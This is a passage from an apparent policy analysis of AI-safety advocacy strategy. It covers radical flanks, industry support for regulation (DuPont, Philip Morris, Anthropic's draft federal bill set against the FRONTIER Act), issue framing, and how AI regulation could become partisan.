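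Violence is the clearest danger to the moderates. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reported that the 20-year-old whom police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Some members of the public celebrated it online, but a legislator deciding whether to meet a safety group is likely to be more cautious than an anonymous commenter. The research on radical tactics gives little reason to expect an attack on a person to help, since Ostarek and colleagues studied nonviolent disruption.

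Moderate organisations have already had to distance themselves from more extreme language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

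Most people who call for a pause, by contrast, combine a radical demand with lawful tactics, as Irreplaceable does in its campaign for a halt to frontier development. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's results suggest that such a demand may not by itself make the public like groups that want audits more. It could still help in negotiations if legislators who fear pressure for a halt come to see audits as a tolerable compromise, but neither the experiments nor the motorway study tested that. The demand also lets opponents of regulation present audits as the first step to a ban. Moderates can limit that risk by writing into a bill exactly what a developer must do to keep operating, but campaigners for a total halt would have no reason to accept such a provision.

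## When part of an industry supports regulation

Companies sometimes campaign for laws they would have to obey. A company's support may reassure legislators who distrust campaigners, and makes it harder for the rest of the industry to argue that nobody could comply. Supporting a law also gives the company influence over its text. A coalition needs to understand why a company is helping, because the company's reasons affect what it will accept and how long it will stay.

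### Why a firm may want rules on itself

A rule may hurt a firm's rivals more than it hurts the firm. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how the firm could profit from this. In their model, a dominant firm competes with many smaller ones. If the smaller firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the higher price brings in more than its own extra costs. Raising rivals' costs is less risky than selling at a loss to ruin them, because the dominant firm can profit at once, even if no rival leaves the market.

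Suppose a large firm makes 10 million units a year at $8 each and sells them for $10, the price at which its smaller rivals break even. Its profit is $20 million. A safety rule then adds $1 to the large firm's cost per unit and $2 to its rivals', because they spread the cost of compliance over fewer sales. The price rises to $12, and the large firm's sales fall to 9 million units as some customers stop buying. It now earns $3 per unit, for a profit of $27 million. Compliance costs the firm $9 million a year, but its profit still rises by $7 million, at its customers' expense. If the rule exempted the smaller rivals, the price would stay at $10 and the large firm's profit would fall to $10 million.

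A firm that expects regulation anyway may also prefer one predictable national law to a series of state laws and lawsuits. Its support then depends on the threat of those alternatives, and in return it will usually ask that the national law preempt state laws.

Finally, the people who run a firm may share the campaigners' aim, even if they also have all the other reasons for supporting regulation. Competition can prevent them from acting alone, since a developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic gave this reason for endorsing California's SB 53, arguing that developers could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also pointed out that other leading developers already had similar practices, so compliance would also cost little.

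In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described what happens when firms and moral campaigners want the same law. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet.

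The danger for the Baptists is that the bootleggers care more about the details. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes how environmentalists and eastern coal producers both backed changes to the Clean Air Act in 1977. The changes led the government to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on new coal power plants, even those burning low-sulphur western coal. Plants therefore had less reason to stop buying from the eastern mines. The book argues that the country could have had cleaner air for less money.

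### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted most controls for the next decade, but in September 1986 it publicly supported international limits. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s.

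James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the prospect of profit from substitutes shaped DuPont's strategy. A popular version of this explanation is that DuPont had substitutes ready and wanted the treaty to create a market for them, but Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the idea that a breakthrough in substitutes came first. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and expanded it once controls were being considered again.

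The wish for a predictable rule fits the timing at least as well. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued to make the EPA regulate CFCs, and American producers feared a domestic law that would not bind their European competitors, as a treaty would. DuPont's support also had limits. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals.

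Campaigners eventually got stricter limits than DuPont had first accepted. The treaty let governments tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, asked Congress to give the FDA that authority and negotiated over a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group. Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill. Limits on advertising tend to favour the brand that smokers already know, and critics called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's best-known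 brand.

Philip Morris's internal documents show other motives for supporting regulation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005) and found that the company hoped regulation would make it look more responsible and improve its position in lawsuits.

The law passed the Senate by 79 votes to 17 in June 2009. It gave the FDA power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes. It banned most flavours but not menthol, and it barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright or cutting their nicotine to zero. Michael Siegel, a public-health researcher, objected that the bargain protected cigarette makers and would make their products seem officially approved. But the law also let the FDA act later without the company's consent, and in 2016 the agency extended its rules to e-cigarettes.

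Philip Morris's support was not enough by itself. The company backed such a bill in 2004, when House negotiators dropped it from a larger package, and in 2008, when the George W. Bush administration threatened a veto. The bill became law only after Barack Obama, who had co-sponsored it as a senator, became president.

### The climate bill that died in the Senate

The US Climate Action Partnership was a more ambitious alliance, founded in January 2007 by four environmental organisations and ten companies, including DuPont, General Electric and Duke Energy. They wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government would set a shrinking limit on emissions and companies would trade permits within it. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill that followed much of the partnership's plan and would have given away most of the permits at first. The Senate never voted on it, and Democratic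 leaders gave up in July 2010.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). The partnership's founders had assumed that business support would bring in Republican votes, but Republican legislators had come to fear conservative activists and primary voters more than they valued the approval of large companies. The climate campaign had little organised support outside Washington to counter those activists, whereas supporters of Obama's health-care law had built a network of organisers across the country. Skocpol recommended a broad popular movement and a simpler policy that would return the money from permits to citizens.

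Joe Romm, a physicist who edited the blog Climate Progress, replied that Skocpol had let Obama off too lightly, because the president put health care first and did little to push the climate bill. Other replies pointed to the recession and the Senate's 60-vote rule. The comparison with health care also has a weakness. All 60 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for the health bill, while 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill. Many of those 44 came from places that depended on coal or heavy industry, and more organisers might not have changed their votes.

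In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate which companies expected to gain or lose from the Waxman-Markey climate bill. They concluded that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, because the expected losers lobbied more effectively than the expected winners. This helps explain why winning over part of an industry may not be enough.

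The partnership's members were also less committed than its public statements suggested. Duke Energy also belonged to a coal lobbying group until September 2009. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, while the bill was still before the Senate. The replies to Skocpol do not refute her main point. A company's endorsement is valuable if it changes a pivotal voter's decision, and by 2010 few Republican senators were following General Electric's position on climate.

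### Anthropic's support for state laws

Anthropic has supported state frontier AI laws more consistently than its competitors. It was the only major AI company to publicly back SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said after the law passed that it could accept it. In Massachusetts, Anthropic joined the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project in supporting a frontier AI bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports.

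*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company's lobbying against the moratorium on state AI laws angered White House officials. But Anthropic also has an interest in predictable rules. Its co-founder Jack Clark told reporters that it had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that it would prefer a single federal standard.

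Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Those measures included independent evaluation, and Anthropic suggested that government explore licences for evaluators. It also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

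### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Its critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Both bills limited their emergency powers to imminent risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in the June House draft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised that threshold as too high, an objection that applies equally to the FRONTIER Act.

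The July version of the FRONTIER Act and the draft differed mainly in who could act and how easily. The table uses the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) for the July version and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) for the draft.

| Issue | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The commerce secretary can order it directly, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge, who owes its judgement no deference |
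| Evaluators | A Commerce official licenses them and can revoke the licence | They certify themselves and need no licence |
| Rulemaking | The same official sets minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| State law | States may not add duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk | States may not add similar duties, and neither legislatures nor state courts may suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

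The bill and Anthropic's draft differ over blocking models, most of all in an emergency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary issue an initial order before completing a full finding, and without warning the developer if the danger left no time. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review that order until a final one had replaced it. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court first. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft would tell the judge to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Because the draft would also take powers away from state courts, he thought it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

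Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding inspections. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the June framework, so by Anthropic's own reasoning it should not have overridden state law.

Bullock nevertheless gave the company some credit, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, in comments collected by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, and a continuing role. Hashim also preferred its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

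Bullock added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had recent grounds for that worry. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from the company's Fable 5 model, which according to LawAI meant in practice withdrawing it from the public. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. This experience helps explain the role the draft gives to judges, though much less why auditors should need no licence.

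Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators. He pointed out that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. He argued that the power to halt a model was open to abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody used that power. The damage threshold came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also cited a change made after that summer's security incidents, which would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model. The FRONTIER Act already covered internal use.

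Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the draft's reliance on courts to weigh costs and benefits. He argued that this approach suits ordinary hazards such as chemicals, but that a loss of control over AI might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case. He also thought the draft was a bad bargaining move, because a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it wants. Legislators could easily treat the requests of the developer friendliest to regulation as the most that any developer should have to accept.

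### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends rules, or the agency that enforces them, to serve itself instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler made the classic argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which a rule is captured only if the industry's own actions shifted it away from the public interest. A firm's support for a rule, or profit from it, is not enough to meet that test.

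In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it was spreading fear to bring about state laws that hurt startups. This theory, known as raising rivals' costs, fits those laws poorly because they place their main duties on large developers. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic could still gain if it found compliance easier than other large developers did. The commentator amuse also warns, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that a shortage of licensed auditors could delay growing companies for months. The article relays a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill.

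Safety advocates instead accuse Anthropic of wanting rules too weak to restrain it. The October draft is evidence for this, because it would replace state laws with a federal one that only Congress could strengthen and would let developers pay auditors who had certified themselves. Sacks also criticised the draft, but for covering too many companies, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The 2025 lobbying counts against a simple version of either charge. A company that wanted only to escape regulation would have welcomed the moratorium, which offered developers relief from state laws without imposing any requirements in return.

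### Telling a useful ally from a diluting one

A coalition can compare what a company supports with what the company already does, even though it can rarely prove the company's motives. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed. A developer that endorses such a modest law has to change little, so the endorsement is little evidence of whether it would accept a duty that slowed it down. The endorsement may still be worth having, because the law stops the developer and its competitors from abandoning the practice later.

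An industry partner is also likely to weaken a bill if it drafts its own benefits precisely but leaves its obligations for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Campaigners can reduce this risk by making preemption take effect only once the federal duties are in force.

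A company's behaviour when the politics change is harder to fake. DuPont moved further towards regulation as the evidence grew, while three members of the climate partnership left before the Senate had decided. Safety advocates were angry with Anthropic partly because it offered less in October than in June, although that summer's security incidents had made strict rules more popular. Another warning sign is that a company belongs to a trade association fighting the bill it supports, as Duke Energy did.

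The safest alliances with a company leave the coalition free to seek stronger rules without it. Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol by a vote, and the FDA could extend its rules to new products. Anthropic's draft closed both comparable routes, federal rulemaking and action by the states. By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If Anthropic backs one of them, it will support rules that others can strengthen over its objections.

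## Framing an issue and keeping it from becoming partisan

Framing means presenting an issue so that one of its aspects dominates people's judgment of it. Campaigners can present an audit law for AI developers as protection against catastrophe or foreign spies, and opponents can present it as a burden on American business. A legislator's vote may depend on which description they have in mind. The frame also affects who joins a coalition, what kind of law it asks for and whether the two parties take opposite sides.

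### Framing, facts and deception

Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe a simple model of framing in *Framing Theory* (2007). A person rates a proposal on several considerations and gives each consideration a weight. Their attitude is the sum of the ratings multiplied by the weights:

attitude = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

Suppose a senator rates an audit law at +4 for safety and −3 for its effect on business, and weights safety at 30% and business at 70%. Her attitude is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9, so she opposes the law. If a campaigner gets her to think of it mainly as a safety measure, the weight on safety might rise to 60% and the weight on business fall to 40%. Her attitude becomes 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = +1.2, and she supports the law, though her ratings of its effects haven't changed.

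New facts change the ratings instead of the weights. If the senator learned that audits were cheap, her rating for business might improve from −3 to −1, which would make her attitude +0.5 at the original weights. A false claim that audits were cheap would have the same effect on her vote, but it would be deceptive. A frame can also be deceptive if it hides what a bill mostly does, for example if campaigners call it a child-safety bill when most of its duties concern biological weapons.

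Public attitudes to AI respond to facts. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human or an algorithmic manager assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers, then surveyed the workers weeks later about AI in public policy. Direct experience of AI had little effect on their views, while factual information shifted them significantly, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

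### How the innocence frame changed the death penalty

For decades, Americans argued mainly about whether the death penalty was moral and whether it deterred crime. In the 1990s, lawyers, journalists and students drew attention to innocent people who had been sentenced to death. Someone who believed that murderers deserved to die could still accept that courts sometimes convicted the wrong person. Framing the issue around innocence therefore gave supporters of the death penalty a reason to want it used less without giving up their principles.

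Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun studied this change in *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008). They coded nearly 4,000 New York Times articles, published from 1960 onwards, by the arguments in them and by whether they favoured or opposed the death penalty. Stories about innocence became much more common around 2000, and coverage overall turned against the death penalty. Death sentences fell from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to fewer than 150 in 2005. Public support fell less, from 80% in 1994 to 64% in 2005 in Gallup's polls. The tone of the news still helped predict the number of death sentences after the researchers controlled for murders and public opinion.

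Falling crime explains only part of the decline in death sentences. From 2000 to 2005, murders rose by about 7% while death sentences fell by more than a third. Changes in the law are harder to rule out. Texas gave juries the option of life without parole in 2005, and the Supreme Court barred death sentences for people with intellectual disabilities in 2002 and for juvenile offenders in 2005. DNA tests also produced new facts, so this is not purely a case of framing. But courts had been releasing innocent people from death row since the 1970s with much less publicity.

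In a survey experiment, Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz (2007) told some respondents that many innocent people were being executed. Support for the death penalty fell among Black Americans but hardly changed among white Americans. A single sentence in an interview is a much weaker treatment than years of news coverage, but the result suggests that the frame did not persuade everyone who heard it. It may have had more influence on prosecutors and jurors, who had to decide whether a particular defendant should die.

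The frame also changed how states used the death penalty more than it changed their laws. Illinois's Republican governor, George Ryan, halted executions in January 2000, after the state had executed 12 people and released 13 from death row since 1977. Illinois abolished the death penalty in 2011, but most states still have it.

### What each AI frame attracts and costs

A frame that attracts new supporters may also lead them to want a different law. The table lists the likely effects of five common frames.

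| Frame | Likely to attract | Likely to repel | Law it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People who fear losing control of advanced AI | People who find the danger far-fetched or a distraction from present harms | Licences, powers to halt a model, international limits |
| Child safety | Parents and social conservatives, as well as many Democrats | Civil-liberties groups that fear censorship and age checks | Rules on chatbots, removal of harmful images |
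| Jobs | Unions and workers who fear replacement | Employers and people who expect AI to create jobs | Limits on workplace AI, retraining, taxes |
| National security | Legislators concerned about China, terrorism or theft of models | People who fear an arms race or more surveillance | Export controls, security standards, government tests |
| Corporate power | The left and populist conservatives | Business-minded legislators and AI companies that support some rules | Liability, competition law, limits on data centres |

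Only the extinction and national-security frames lead directly to rules on how companies develop frontier models. The other three lead more naturally to rules on products, workplaces or companies.

Opponents of regulation also use the national-security frame to argue against delaying American developers. After several AI executives called for stronger safeguards in September 2026, President Trump rejected new guardrails as a constraint that would help China, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026).

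Framing AI regulation around jobs may appeal across party lines more than most other frames. In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, described in a Social Europe article, left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules on workplace AI than those on the right, but people across the political spectrum changed their answers depending on how AI would affect jobs. Demand for strict rules was highest when workers lost jobs and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Radical-right voters were as sensitive to these effects as anyone else.

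In experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. For public opinion, this answers the objection of many AI-ethics advocates that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Legislators, however, have limited time and could still drop one problem to work on another.

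Campaigners may not need to convince the public of extinction risk to win support for rules on frontier AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that American respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included federal tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

### Concern and willingness to act

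People often tell pollsters they are worried about an issue but do nothing about it. Social Change Lab, a British research group, calls this the "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund proposal for funding to study the problem.

In March 2026 the lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered harms including job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The lab describes the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. AI's effect on the environment was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. Jobs ranked much lower than the environment, although they are the harm people mention most often unprompted. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was.

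On the lab's index of willingness to act, the environment scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. The lab also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is better evidence than the order in the middle. If each participant read only one argument, about 300 people read each. If the true share willing to sign a petition were a quarter in two such groups, chance alone could easily make their results differ by up to seven percentage points. The trial also covered only Britain. The lab receives funding from the Climate Emergency Fund and addressed its article to climate campaigners, who have an obvious interest in the result. The trial was preregistered, which reduces that concern, though a replication by another group would reduce it more.

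Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Jobs came to mind first, however, and the environment did most to make people willing to act. A poll that asked only about concern would have misled campaigners about which issue to use to draw people to a town hall.

Even stated willingness to act can overstate what people will do. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. Three made people say they were more willing to act. Only one, which showed that protest works, got more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was two percentage points.

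People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. People told Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues that a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. But when the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 social media users, urgent instructions and pictures of local floods did better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

These results suggest that it would be hard to build a mass movement around extinction risk, but a campaign aimed at legislators needs far fewer people. By December 2025, the British campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 UK parliamentarians to support rules on superintelligent AI. Signing a statement of support commits a politician to less than voting for a law, but the example suggests that the message that mobilises the public least can still work in private meetings.

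The environmental frame has the opposite problem. It can fill a town hall, but with people who want limits on data centres rather than on AI models. Campaigners could also ask them to support rules on frontier models, but no published trial has shown how many would agree.

### The Take It Down Act

Stories about particular people can make a distant technology seem like a personal threat. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read either about a single victim of an AI risk or statistics about the same problem. Both made people more concerned, but the stories about a victim had a significantly larger effect, which the paper attributes to their vividness.

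The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the clearest American example of what such stories can achieve. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill in 2024. Berry and other victims campaigned for it, and Melania Trump later joined them. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

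The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three years if a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not require companies to test image generators or stop them from producing these images, and victims cannot use it to sue the company that built the tool.

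That limit mattered around the beginning of 2026, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of women and children, causing an international outcry. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Grok eventually restricted the feature to paying subscribers after governments threatened bans and opened investigations. The American law covered publishing and removing such images, but the complaint was that xAI had built a product that would make them for anyone.

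The bill also succeeded because it required little of AI developers. Meta and Snap supported it, and removing images was already part of their business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that people could abuse the removal process to censor lawful material, but few legislators wanted to vote against the victims. Cruz, who wrote the law, also led the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI and later blocked the bill for a federal AI safety board. The framing had won his support for punishing a particular abuse but had not changed his view of AI regulation in general.

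Advocates of frontier rules cannot easily copy this campaign, because they want to prevent a catastrophe that has no victims yet. They can point to people harmed by existing AI systems, but then the obvious remedy will be a law against that harm.

### What makes an issue partisan

An issue has become partisan when people can work out their position on it from their party. A coalition that needs votes from both parties has a strong reason to prevent this, especially if either party can block a law. AI had not become very partisan by early 2026. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and described AI as not yet strongly polarising. They also found that people knew little about it, so party leaders may still be able to shape opinion.

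Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, when members of the two parties often worked together. They identify four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party dispute:

- **The problem.** Legislators divide if a bill addresses something the parties already fight about, such as racial inequality.
- **The policy tool.** Republicans tend to accept notices and disclosure more readily than formal regulation or a larger government.
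- **The participants.** A contest between business groups and civil-rights groups invites legislators to take their usual sides.
- **The policy subsystem.** An AI bill can inherit the existing disputes of the area it belongs to, such as policing or insurance.

Advocates can sometimes choose which policy area a law falls under. Sponsors of a facial recognition law, for example, could treat it as a matter of policing, education or privacy, depending on where opposition is weakest. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It differs from choosing between a court and a legislature because a single legislature can treat the same technology as different kinds of problem.

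Reframing a bill can win votes but also weaken the resulting law, as it did in Idaho. In 2019, legislators there considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first said that the software might be racially biased, but some committee members rejected the idea. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then focused on the software's secrecy, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box." He also dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, and the public gained the right to inspect the software's documents.

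Chaney had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments. The software threatened their business because courts using it might release more defendants without bail. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that industries threatened by AI can make regulation easier for Republicans to support.

In 2019, the Illinois legislature passed a law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. The law had support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.

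In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side, and civil-rights and consumer groups on the other. A 2022 bill that restricted facial recognition in schools and police forces was stricter in some ways but won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and the association of police chiefs favoured a pause in buying the technology. The bills differed in all four triggers, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

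Jacobson and colleagues also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, but only 129 offices in 44 states replied, fewer than one in 50. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. Of the respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI straight away, with no significant difference between the parties. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, however, so the survey could easily have missed a party gap of 15 points.

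The survey did find some partisan gaps too large to put down to chance. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans. Autonomous weapons, the issue that most alarmed people in Social Change Lab's British research, could therefore divide American legislators by party.

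The four cases also include only laws that passed. Researchers would learn more about the danger from bills that died because they became partisan, but Jacobson and colleagues left such bills out because they have thinner records. They add that developers have since become better at lobbying and that later proposals have included stronger measures, so cooperation may now be harder than it was in 2022.

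### How American environmentalism became partisan

Jeffery Heninger, who studied the history of the environmental movement, thinks AI safety advocates should learn from its mistakes. Republicans and Democrats both supported the main environmental laws of the 1970s, and in 1990 the Republican president George H. W. Bush signed a major law on air pollution. Environmental policy later became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger argues that this was not inevitable, because the issue stayed less partisan in some European and East Asian countries.

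In his account, environmentalists made Al Gore their main political ally as he rose from the House to the Senate and the vice-presidency, but did not build equally strong relationships with rising Republicans. They then lost two important fights over poorly designed policies. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax, which applied to energy rather than greenhouse gases and had exemptions for favoured industries. It failed in the Senate, and Republicans who had campaigned against it took the House in 1994. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, although the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against that kind of treaty.

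The movement's attention had also shifted from local pollution to climate change. People who vote for different parties can unite in a dispute about a nearby river, but they share fewer local interests in a global problem. Environmental groups later took liberal positions on unrelated subjects, which made it harder for conservatives to join them. Heninger thinks partisanship could still have been slowed. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change, and Gore could have worked with a prominent Republican on his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*.

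This history fits Heninger's advice but does not prove that following it would have worked. He acknowledges that this is only one case and that fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame. American politics was also becoming more partisan on many other subjects, so Republicans might have turned against climate policy even if environmentalists had courted them more carefully. The 95 to 0 vote shows that Democrats had doubts about the treaty too, so the treaty is a better example of a badly prepared proposal than of a party dispute.

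### Should AI safety advocates avoid the parties?

Heninger advises AI safety advocates to find allies in both parties, avoid taking positions on unrelated issues and be careful about proposing flawed laws. Anton Leicht agrees that party labels are dangerous but doubts that better presentation will remove them. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argues that the fight over California's SB 1047 left behind an organised opposition ready for the next bill. He would have preferred advocates to build public institutions for testing AI before asking for binding rules.

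In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after Trump returned to office, Leicht says that advocates cannot simply rename AI safety "AI security" to please Republicans. A legislator's staff can find out in minutes that the same people supported SB 1047, and will ask what has changed. Advocates would have to give up some of their policies to gain real Republican support. In terms of Chong and Druckman's model, a new frame will not shift the weights much if the listener already sees the proposal as the other party's policy.

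Leicht also warned against "poisoned wins", such as state laws or alliances with opponents of data centres that would tie safety advocates to unpopular causes. Later events have only partly supported this argument. California and New York passed frontier AI laws, which gave advocates rules to defend in Congress but also helped provoke the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation. Opposition to data centres, however, turned out to be popular. Truthout cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area, with opposition in both parties.

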